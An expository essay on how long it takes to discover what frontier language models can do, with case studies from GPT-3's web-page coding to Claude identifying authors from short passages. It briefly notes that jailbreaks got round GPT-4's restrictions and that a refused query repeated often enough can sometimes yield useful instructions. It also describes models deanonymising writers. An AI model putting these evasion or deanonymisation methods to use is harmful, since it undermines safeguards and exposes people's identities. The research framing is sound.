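# The Time Gap Between Training a Frontier AI Model and Knowing What It Can Do

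## Training, release and what counts as discovering a capability

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and operate software. The developer chooses the training data, the size of the network and the amount of computation. The model acquires its skills during training rather than having them programmed individually, so the developer has no list of them when training ends. People find out what the model can do by trying it, and sometimes they are still discovering capabilities years later.

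Developers can predict some results of training, but specific skills are harder to predict. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by extrapolating from models trained with one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass part of a programming test. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) argues that models with lower loss tend to be more useful, but that loss does little to predict when a specific ability will appear. A model may fail at a task every time, while a new model trained the same way at five or ten times the scale may do it well. The paper compares paying for a larger training run to buying a mystery box, because the laboratory has little way of knowing in advance which abilities it will get.

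### From pretraining to retirement

Pretraining comes first and takes much of the data and computer time. The model receives text a word at a time and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually followed. Training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of such models. It also estimated that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms, because both improve so quickly.

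Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If a user gives it an instruction, it may just write more instructions. Post-training teaches it to respond instead. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining. The feedback stage did not raise its exam scores, and without active effort it lowered them. Post-training made the model easier to direct, whereas the base model needed careful prompting to answer questions at all. This finding covers one model in 2023 and may not hold for models with much heavier post-training.

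GPT-4 is a convenient example because OpenAI published dates for it. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, training finished in August 2022. "Training" here presumably means pretraining, since OpenAI then spent six months on alignment, which means making the model follow users' intentions within set limits. In August 2022, OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe the model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They tested early versions, including one that OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, and precursors of the launch version. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own staff used GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, which is known as internal deployment. The company ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023 and released it on 14 March, giving ordinary customers their first access about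 seven months after training ended.

The testers in those seven months examined only part of what the weights could support. OpenAI put image input and custom fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) outside the card's scope. The card focused on two fine-tuned versions rather than the base model, because expert testers had found the base model hard to use effectively. At release, customers got only text input, through ChatGPT's paid tier and the API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model. Image input went to a single partner at first, so its public release date is later than the one for text.

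OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 after its release, having announced that it would update the model regularly as more people used it. In the API, the name "gpt-4" pointed to whichever version the company currently recommended, and developers who wanted the launch version had to request a dated snapshot, gpt-4-0314. ChatGPT users often can't choose a version. On 16 March 2026, for instance, OpenAI changed the conversational tone of GPT-5.3 Instant without changing its name. Someone who finds a new ability in "the same model" a year after launch may therefore be using different weights from those released at launch.

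The last stage is retirement, which happens in steps. *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, gave 30 April 2025 as the date GPT-4 would leave ChatGPT. (One user claimed in reply that the label had really covered a variant, GPT-4 Turbo, since November 2023, which shows how little customers could be sure of.) According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the launch snapshot stayed in the API until 26 March 2026, three years and twelve days after release. The company scheduled the June 2023 snapshot for shutdown on 23 October 2026. After a shutdown, the standard API refuses requests for the model, although OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity for longer. The window can be much shorter. GPT-5.1, whose API snapshot is dated 13 November 2025, left ChatGPT four months later. Outsiders mostly stop exploring a closed model when they lose access. An open-weight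 model, whose weights anyone can download, has no such end date, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability here means what a model can do under some feasible way of using it, whether or not it does so by default. Propensity means what the model tends to do in ordinary use. GPT-4's launch version shows how much the two can differ. OpenAI found that its propensity to respond to requests for disallowed content was 82 per cent lower than GPT-3.5's. But the company also acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions, still worked, so the model could still produce at least some of the content it usually refused to produce. For the same reason, OpenAI often described GPT-4's risks using the behaviour of GPT-4-early, the version with the fewest safeguards.

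Whether a model counts as having a capability depends on what "feasible" means. A prompt that already contains the answer should not count, and neither should a billion random attempts from which someone who knows the answer picks the right one. Many methods fall between these extremes and a plainly worded question, including worked examples in the prompt, software tools, many hours of computation and further training. A laboratory with a team of engineers can feasibly do things that a hobbyist cannot. Because there is no natural place to draw the line, a statement that a model "can" or "cannot" do something is clear only when it specifies the method and the resources allowed.

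A latent capability is one that the trained weights support but ordinary prompts do not show. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a task, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test found and the performance that better elicitation would reach. A little notation makes the relation exact. Let *s*(*m*) be the model's score on a task under method *m*, let *M* be the set of all feasible methods, and let *T* be the methods that the testers tried. Then

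capability = max of *s*(*m*) over *M*

test result = max of *s*(*m*) over *T*

elicitation gap = capability − test result

Leaving aside luck and measurement error, the gap cannot be negative, because *T* is only a part of *M*. The test result is therefore a lower bound on the capability. Testers cannot calculate how far the capability exceeds that bound, because they would need the scores of methods that nobody has tried. They usually learn that there was a gap when somebody finds a better method.

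### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

Early users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, ran into this problem almost at once. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had been using it to generate poems, parodies and dialogues, tweeted: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling means having the model generate text.) A commenter copied the tweet into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion thread on the website MetaFilter, on 18 July 2020. Branwen added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed", a prompt and settings that worked were eventually found, and that the fault had been the user's. arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from the same month, likewise concluded that a failed task shows only that the prompt did not work. Its author gave the model four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each,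 to show how much a small change in wording could affect the quality.

Under this definition, a model has a capability if at least one feasible method works, so a single working example is enough to prove it. Proving that a model lacks a capability would require showing that every feasible method fails, which no finite set of trials can do. Repeating the same prompt does not help much either. If a tester runs one prompt 100 times without a success, the success rate for that prompt is below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but a different prompt could have any success rate.

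A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, and the better the search, the stronger the evidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some capability. A failure lowers that estimate to about 44 per cent if the tests would find an existing capability one time in five, and to about 9 per cent if they would find it nine times in ten. But the tester has to guess how likely the search was to succeed, and when GPT-3 was new people guessed badly. Still, not every observed weakness is the tester's fault. Bowman thought positive results on well-designed measures were much more reliable than negative ones, but he also pointed to tasks as simple as handling negation, where models showed what looked like systematic weaknesses even when people tried in good faith to get better behaviour.

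Bowman observed that a single correct performance is weak evidence that a model can do a task in general, particularly if somebody chose it for a demonstration. The model may have memorised that example, or a shortcut that fits it, from the training data. One success proves only that the model produced that output once, so proving a general skill takes repeated success on fresh instances of the task, using a method that does not supply the answer. The asymmetry remains, because a tester can meet that standard with a finite amount of work.

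### Measuring the discovery lag

The discovery lag is the time from the end of a model's training to the first documented demonstration of a given capability. Measuring it requires deciding when training ended and what counts as a demonstration. In a hypothetical case based on GPT-4's real dates, a user notices an unexpected skill in June 2023 and tells nobody, someone else publishes an example in September, and a research group measures the skill on several hundred new problems in December.

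| Start of the clock | Private sighting, June 2023 | Publication, September 2023 | Reliable measurement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, August 2022 | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| Release, March 2023 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The lag for one skill in one model can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 16 months, depending on the dates used. The earlier start date is better for measuring how long an ability went unnoticed in the weights, and the later one for measuring how quickly the public finds things once it has access. If post-training added the skill, neither date is right, and the lag should be measured from the first checkpoint (saved version of the weights) that had it.

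The first private sighting of a capability would best show when anybody first knew of it, but such sightings are seldom recorded, and a person who finds something valuable or dangerous may have good reason to keep quiet. Reliable measurement can come long after everyone in the field accepts that the capability exists. First publication is the practical compromise, though it depends on people's willingness to publish as well as their success in finding capabilities. If a developer does not disclose when training ended, the release date has to be used instead, which makes the gap look shorter than it was.

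A worse problem is that capabilities nobody has found have no recorded lag. If a model has ten latent capabilities that people will find after 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 18, 24, 36 and 60 months, a researcher who looks a year after training sees the first six and calculates an average lag of 5 months. The true average is 16.8 months. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, but they know how many patients they enrolled, whereas nobody knows how many capabilities remain undiscovered.

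The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between old and new models. Five months after training, a researcher studying the imaginary model would have seen four discoveries, with an average lag of 3 months. Discoveries would seem to come faster in this model than in an older one with exactly the same pattern, only because less time had passed. Early retirement has a similar effect, since few people can discover anything in a model after its shutdown. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people write up late and surprising finds but rarely record something a model did on its first day as a "discovery". A collection of famous cases can therefore show that long lags happen, but not how long the typical lag is, and it is uncertain whether an estimate based on those cases would be too high or too low.

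Developers decide whether to release a model before these questions are resolved. OpenAI described its GPT-4 system card as not comprehensive and wrote that it expected to learn more over time. Bowman made the general claim in 2023 that developers have limited awareness of what a model can do when they decide whether to deploy it. He wrote that no known evaluation or analysis could rule out surprises like chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3, where the model writes out its steps, which users discovered only after the model was in wide use. He made this claim in a part of his paper that he described as more speculative in places than the rest, and he did not estimate how often such surprises occur or how large they are. The claim also concerned only the methods known in early 2023, and a procedure that could reliably set an upper limit on a model's capabilities before release would overturn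 it.

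## Capabilities found after a model was already in use

The best-known late discoveries concern GPT-3. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 and gave the first invited users API access in June. Like most models, GPT-3 has no published date for the end of its training, so most of the lags below are measured from the day outsiders could first use the model.

### GPT-3 in the summer of 2020

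On 17 July 2020, five weeks after the API opened, web developer Sharif Shameem tweeted that he had built a working React app by describing it to GPT-3. (React is a JavaScript library for making web pages that respond to the user.) *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends*, a post on a programmers' forum, preserves the tweet and some of the alarm it caused. Shameem had already made a simpler tool. According to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up from the API's first weeks, the user described a page layout and the tool turned GPT-3's reply into a working display. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* explained in 2020 that the trick was to steer the model into writing web code instead of ordinary prose. After that, it would respond to a request for a button that looked like a watermelon. Business Insider described another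 request, for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons. Two other developers, Harley Turan and Sonny Lazuardi, got similar results in the same weeks, so the ability did not depend on one particular prompt. Nobody seems to have counted the failures.

The JavaScript websites were news to OpenAI too, if Dario Amodei, an OpenAI research executive who later co-founded Anthropic, remembered correctly. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* reproduces a press report of a talk in which Amodei said that the company had noticed two unexpected skills during training, speaking Italian and coding in Python, but learned about the websites from a user's tweet. I would not call this even a modest surprise, because someone at the company could have guessed it from the model's ability to code in Python.

 

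Amodei concluded that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* repeats the remark and applies it to ChatGPT, which had a million users within five days. But a far smaller group of curious people with different jobs was enough to find the website skill in July 2020, when OpenAI was still inviting people from a waiting list.

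Other users found a way to improve GPT-3's arithmetic. The GPT-3 paper had reported that the model failed at most multiplication beyond the simplest. Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early API users and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a version that ran on GPT-3. They wrote a fictional conversation in which a character solved the problem one step at a time, and the model's answers improved. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, which places the discovery on the message board 4chan, compares the model's own output to scratch paper. The model can use each step it has written to compute the next.

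The evidence from that summer is thin. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early post about the technique, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two running copies, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep the total. The model managed small additions but struggled with large ones. The author reported almost giving up several times, and a reader who tried something similar in AI Dungeon got much less impressive results. Still, these were public demonstrations of step-by-step arithmetic within about two months of the model's release.

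### The papers of 2022, and which model they tested

Researchers returned to the idea of having models write out their working several times before it became famous. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to use a "scratchpad". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that large models could write out their working without extra training. The prompt contained eight sample problems with full working, followed by a new question. The comparison prompt gave only the answers to its sample problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, including the working more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number measures its size.) On one-step problems, it helped very little or lowered scores. Small models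 produced fluent but illogical working and scored worse than with the comparison prompt. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

The paper also tested some more mundane explanations on PaLM and another Google model, LaMDA. To check whether the model just needed to produce more text before answering, the researchers had it write a row of dots. To check whether the working helped only by bringing up relevant facts, they asked for it after the answer. Neither variant did much better than the ordinary prompt. Asking for an equation alone did not help much on GSM8K either. Researchers therefore had to find a fairly specific technique, in which the model writes out steps in words before the answer.

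Kojima, Gu and colleagues then removed the sample problems in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. Other wordings did worse on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5 per cent, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2 per cent. That phrase had appeared in a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell, who had not measured its effect across a benchmark. By November 2022 an automated search for better wording had raised accuracy slightly further, to 82.0 per cent on MultiArith and 43.0 on GSM8K, according to *Large Language Models Are Human-Level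 Prompt Engineers* (2022).

Some of the gains in the Kojima paper come from a weak baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some inference, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent, but the gain disappeared when the researchers changed the phrase they used to extract the answer. The plain prompt then scored 54.3 per cent and the step-by-step prompt 52.3. On MultiArith, the gain remained after the same change, with accuracy rising from 22.7 to 79.3 per cent.

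The large numbers come from text-davinci-002, which both papers used as their main or largest OpenAI model. It is a later model than the GPT-3 of 2020, though people often tell this story as one about GPT-3's reasoning going unnoticed until 2022. Wei and colleagues could say only that text-davinci-002 "presumably" corresponded to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI later listed it in the GPT-3.5 series, which was trained on a newer mixture of text and code, but outside researchers did not know this at the time.

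Fortunately, Kojima and colleagues also ran the original model, called davinci, and an intermediate one. These are their MultiArith scores, in per cent:

| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (the 2020 GPT-3) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
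| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

The famous sentence gained the 2020 model about 16 points, against 61 for text-davinci-002. With worked examples the old model did much better, rising from 8.1 to 44.3 per cent. So it did have a latent capability, and a large one relative to its ordinary score, but it still got more than half of these fairly easy problems wrong. The strong performance that made the technique famous needed further training as well as a better prompt. (Whether such training adds an ability or only makes an old one easier to reach is a separate question.)

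The dates also need correcting. OpenAI used data up to June 2021 for text-davinci-002, and the Kojima paper appeared in May 2022, so the 78.7 per cent result came less than 11 months after training ended. For the 2020 model, the lag depends on what counts as a demonstration. Players showed arithmetic in steps within about two months, so the field's most famous long lag is short if it is counted to the first documented demonstration. The size of the effect was not measured on MultiArith, or widely noticed, until 23 months after the API opened, although the test dates from 2015 and anyone with access could have run it in 2020.

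People in the field disagree about how much the delay mattered. Some think the idea stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon and that laboratories lost time as a result. Others doubt that the game was the source, and say that laboratories had discussed the idea many times and that it caught on in 2022 because models had become good enough to benefit. The scores above don't show who had the idea first, but they give the second view some support, since a researcher who tried the bare instruction on the 2020 model would have seen it fail four times out of five.

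### Twenty-three tasks that models were failing

The Kojima paper also reported gains beyond arithmetic, on two tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many research groups. Accuracy rose from 49.3 to 67.5 per cent at working out dates, and from 31.3 to 52.4 per cent at keeping track of objects as people swapped them.

Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, selected 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which no earlier model result had beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. When they gave models worked examples with the reasoning written out, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and Codex, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, on 17. Both models had come out in the spring of 2022, six or seven months before the paper appeared in October.

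The prompt did not account for all of the jump from 0 to 17, because Codex was not among the models whose failures had defined the set. Comparing two prompts on the same model is fairer. Codex averaged about 57 per cent with answer-only examples and about 74 per cent with examples that included reasoning, while the average human rater scored about 68 per cent. The change of prompt moved Codex from below the average rater to above it, and a reader of the original BIG-bench results would have wrongly ranked the average rater above the model.

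### Chess, which people measured, and authorship, which they mostly did not

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Within days, users noticed that it played good chess if the prompt looked like the written record of a game. The same month, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had the model play many games against a chess engine for *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023). He estimated its strength at roughly 1750 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, about the level of a good club player, though it made an illegal move in about 16 per cent of games. OpenAI's chat models, which most people were using, played worse. The ability was probably measured so soon after its discovery because chess has free engines to test against and an agreed rating scale.

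Early evidence that a model can recognise an author from a piece of writing comes from janus, a pseudonymous researcher with access to GPT-4's base model. Janus gave the model the text of a comment from an online discussion, followed by the words "comment by", and looked at the probabilities for what came next. The comment was by Gwern, and the model gave a probability of 84.6 per cent to the fragment "gw" and 7.5 per cent to "G", which together make up the 92 per cent that people usually quote. For a comment by Beth Barnes, who runs an AI testing organisation, the figure was about 6 per cent, which is high for one name out of all possible names but too low to identify the author.

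These probabilities were measured on only two comments, and Gwern was an easy target because he had more than 11,000 comments on the same forum. Another user got the ordinary ChatGPT to name him on the third prompt, so the skill was not confined to the base model. *Language Models Model Us* had described the result by May 2024, and gives the comment's length as 300 words. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the lag was at most 21 months. It may have been much shorter, since janus also mentioned two earlier incidents but did not know whether any record of them survived.

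The same skill turned up in an open-weight model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, about 19 months after Meta released it in July 2024. *The many masks LLMs wear* (Understanding AI, early 2026) describes giving the model 143 words of a recent article by Timothy B. Lee, whom the model identified as the writer. Lee wrote the passage after the model's release, so the model could not have memorised it. This is one success with one well-published writer, and by the time of this test people knew from GPT-4 that the skill existed and was worth trying.

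The journalist Kelsey Piper already had a test ready for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's spring 2026 model. She had been giving new models unpublished passages of her own and asking who wrote them, and they usually gave flattering wrong answers. On 17 April 2026 she announced that a model had passed. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that she had a friend repeat the test on another computer and also ran it through the API, in case her account was revealing her identity, and that the answer was the same each time. Her own article, The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, puts the length needed at about 150 words. The columnist Megan McArdle tried the test with an unpublished novel. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes her as finding that Claude needed 1,132 words of the opening chapter,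 and fewer for a eulogy.

Piper also tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and the model could not identify them. jefftk, in *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, gave models four college application drafts he had written in 2003, and they did not identify him from any. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, offers a less impressive explanation for the successes: Piper is the best-known writer in a particular style, so a model that simply named the most famous person who writes that way would get her right. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to collect passages by obscure writers who sound like Piper and count how often the model names her. Without such a test, the author cases show that models can identify some prolific writers, but give no success rate for anybody else.

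### A kernel flaw and an Erdős problem

The discovery of a new software flaw is easier to verify, because the software's maintainers can check it. OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 16 April 2025. On 22 May, 36 days later, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

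Heelan had first tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about, which it found in 8 of 100 runs. When he gave it much more of the code, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but the new flaw also appeared in the results. A tester who stopped after ten runs would miss a flaw 43 per cent of the time if the model found it in 8 per cent of runs, and about 90 per cent of the time if the model found it in 1 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months before o3, found the known flaw in 3 of 100 runs, so a publicly available model already had some of this skill but succeeded rarely enough that testers could overlook it.

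Mathematics offers a similar check, since a computer can verify a proof written in a suitable formal language. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. About four weeks later, in early January 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used its Pro version and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, to settle problem 728 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. Because two systems and the people who ran them contributed to the result, it is hard to say how much GPT-5.2 Pro could have done alone.

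A correct proof from a model may already have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. That is useful, but it is a different skill from solving an open problem. Tao knew of no earlier solution to problem 728, and anyone can establish little more than that soon after a result appears.

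### The lags side by side

The table includes both quick and slow discoveries, but an average of the last column would still be meaningless. GPT-3 appears twice for step-by-step reasoning because the first demonstration and the measurement were far apart. The lag for GPT-4's base model is counted from the end of training because OpenAI never offered that model to the general public.

| Model | Start date | What people found | When | Lag | Evidence |
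|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | June 2020 | Writes working web pages from a description | July 2020 | About 5 weeks | Demonstrations by several developers |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | June 2020 | Does arithmetic in steps | July 2020 | Under 2 months | Anecdotal |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | June 2020 | Worked examples raise MultiArith from 8.1 to 44.3 per cent | May 2022 | 23 months | Measured |
| text-davinci-002 | After June 2021 (end of training) | One sentence raises MultiArith from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent | May 2022 | Under 11 months | Measured |
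| PaLM and Codex | Spring 2022 | Beat average raters on 10 and 17 of 23 hard tasks | October 2022 | 6 to 7 months | Measured |
| GPT-4 base model | August 2022 (end of training) | Names the author of a comment | By May 2024 | At most 21 months | Probabilities for two comments |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | Plays chess at about 1750 Elo | September 2023 | Days | Measured |
| Llama 3.1 405B base model | July 2024 | Names the author of a new article | Early 2026 | About 19 months | Anecdotal, one writer |
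| o3 | April 2025 | Finds an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel | May 2025 | 36 days | Confirmed flaw; known flaw found in 8 of 100 runs |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, with Aristotle | December 2025 | Solves Erdős problem 728 | January 2026 | About 4 weeks | Machine-checked proof |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Names the author of unpublished passages | April 2026 | Probably days | Anecdotal, a few writers |

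## Why finding a capability can take years

Some of the discoveries in the last section took days and others took nearly two years. Part of the difference is chance. On the first afternoon, testers will find a capability that appears in one prompt out of ten, but they may test for months without finding one that appears in one prompt out of a million.

### Rare successes

Let *p* be the probability that a single prompt produces an example of some capability, and let *n* be the number of prompts. If the prompts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of seeing at least one example is

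1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who finds no example in *n* prompts can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the approximate value of *p* at which the same expression, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equals 0.05.

Suppose one prompt in a million reveals a certain ability. A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If the testers see nothing, they can conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. They would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the ability at least once. If the released model receives 10 million prompts a day, the ability will appear about ten times a day.

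The example is, if anything, kind to the testers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual size of a test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. They were studying harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for useful ones. They also let the probability differ from one query to the next, so that the chance of at least one example becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Many of the queries they measured had a small but non-zero probability, below 1 per cent, of producing the output in question. (They went on to use these probabilities to forecast rare outputs before release.)

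An average success rate of one in a million can describe very different models. Every prompt might work one time in a million, or one prompt in a million might work every time. In the second case, a tester who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the ability, while a tester who runs 10,000 different prompts once each has a 1 in 100 chance. But *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually run each prompt only once or twice, so a prompt with no observed failures may still have a real chance of producing one. Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between trying more prompts and repeating each one more often.

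Public use also tests fewer of a model's capabilities than the number of prompts suggests, because most people ask for things they already expect the model to do. Ten million requests for emails and homework help may include very few attempts to identify the author of an anonymous text. The number of prompts also falls when users move to a newer model.

### Noticing and reporting

An example in someone's chat adds nothing to public knowledge until that person recognises it and tells others. If a model receives *N* prompts a day and users report a fraction *r* of the examples, the average wait for the first report is 1/(*Npr*) days. In the example above, the ability appears ten times a day. If users report one occurrence in a thousand, the first report takes 100 days on average. The wait varies by chance. Half the time the first report comes within 69 days, but one time in twenty it takes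 more than 300.

Testers have an advantage because they may read every output carefully. If they miss nothing, their 10,000 prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of producing a report, the same as one day of public use. Public use is more likely to produce a report eventually only because it continues day after day.

The figure of one in a thousand is only an assumption, and there seems to be no good measurement of the real fraction. It might be small because the user has to know both that the answer is right and that it is surprising. Somebody whose chatbot correctly names the author of a paragraph may think it was lucky, or assume that everybody knows it can do this. A product can also hide what its underlying model can do. AI Dungeon's makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes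 how players could steer it to any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's capabilities through what looked like a game.

Rarity and poor reporting can easily explain a lag of several months for a model with modest use, but they are a less convincing explanation for very popular models. With a billion prompts a day, the first report of the one-in-a-million ability would take one day on average. The average wait would reach two years only if fewer than two prompts in a trillion led to a report. When a capability of a widely used model goes unnoticed that long, the more likely explanation is that hardly anybody is using the model in the right way.

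### Methods that nobody has invented

*p* is the share of prompts that use a suitable method multiplied by that method's success rate. If two prompts in a million use the method and it works half the time, *p* is one in a million. A researcher who knows the method would expect a success by about the second attempt. This is why late discoveries can look obvious afterwards, even though the ability was rare in ordinary use.

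If nobody has invented the method, the first factor is close to zero, and so is *p*. Even 3.65 billion attempts, a year of use at 10 million prompts a day, could fail to reveal the capability. The detection formula then gives no useful estimate of the lag, which depends on when somebody thinks of the method. GPT-3's gains from worked examples with written reasoning are one such case.

### Missing complements

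Many methods for revealing a capability depend on the available tools, input limits and prices. A model that could repair a large program cannot show this until somebody gives it tools for opening files and running code. If a service accepts only a few pages of text at a time, users cannot find out whether the model could spot a contradiction between the first and last chapters of a book. Testing can also be too expensive. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, seeing one success costs $10 on average at one cent an attempt, but $1,000 at one dollar an attempt, and few people will pay $1,000 for an ability they have no reason to expect.

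A capability can also go unnoticed because the right people or tests are missing. It may take a specialist to ask the right question or understand why the answer is good. The task has to be hard enough, since two models can both get full marks on school arithmetic even if only one can do research mathematics. Someone also has to be able to check the result, because a correct answer to an open question may look no different from a plausible wrong one.

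If a capability needs several complements, the search can't really begin until the last one is available. Suppose suitable tools appear 6 months after training, an affordable price after 14 months, and a hard enough test after 20. Adding the 100-day wait from the earlier example puts the first report at about 23 months. Faster progress on the tools would not have shortened the delay.

Two medical trials show how much a model's benefit depends on how people use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor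 and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then synthesised the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy was 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources.

The first trial measured GPT-4's own diagnostic skill, so that skill was never hidden. The trial did not show how much the model could help a doctor under a better procedure. Someone who looked only at the doctors' scores would have concluded that the model added almost nothing. This is one example from one profession, so it provides little evidence of how often a missing complement hides a skill completely.

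### Refusals and short answers

Post-training can also hide an ability from ordinary users. If a model says it cannot do something, many people will believe it and stop. In the one-in-a-million example, suppose post-training makes the model refuse 99 of every 100 requests that would have revealed the ability. The rate falls to one in 100 million, and the average wait for a report rises from 100 days to 10,000, or about 27 years. But models seldom refuse a request every time. Jones and colleagues found that a query the model usually refuses can sometimes produce useful instructions if it is repeated often enough.

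Short answers can also hide a model's ability on tasks that need written working. If a model has been trained to answer straight away, the user may see a wrong number and have no particular reason to suspect that a longer reply would have been right.

An ability may also affect a model's probabilities without appearing in its replies. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models, chiefly a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, could detect that researchers had planted a concept in their internal activity. The signal weakened in the final layers of the network, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. With one question and no supporting document in the prompt, planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. With a vaguer question, the probability rose by 36 percentage points, but the model might have been able to answer that question from a more direct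 effect of the planted concept. The paper raises the possibility that other capabilities are hidden in the same way, but does not claim that this is likely or common. Detecting a planted concept is a fairly unusual skill, so the result is weak evidence about the capabilities people usually care about.

Post-training can also shorten the search. The released GPT-4 was easier to direct than its base model, so millions of people who would never write a careful prompt could try things out. Whether post-training speeds up or delays a discovery depends on the skill, particularly on whether the training makes the model less likely to show it.

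### Smooth loss, uneven skills

These delays would matter less if developers could predict which skills a new model would have, because they would know what to test. They can predict the model's loss, but this helps little because loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and a large change in one skill hardly moves it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

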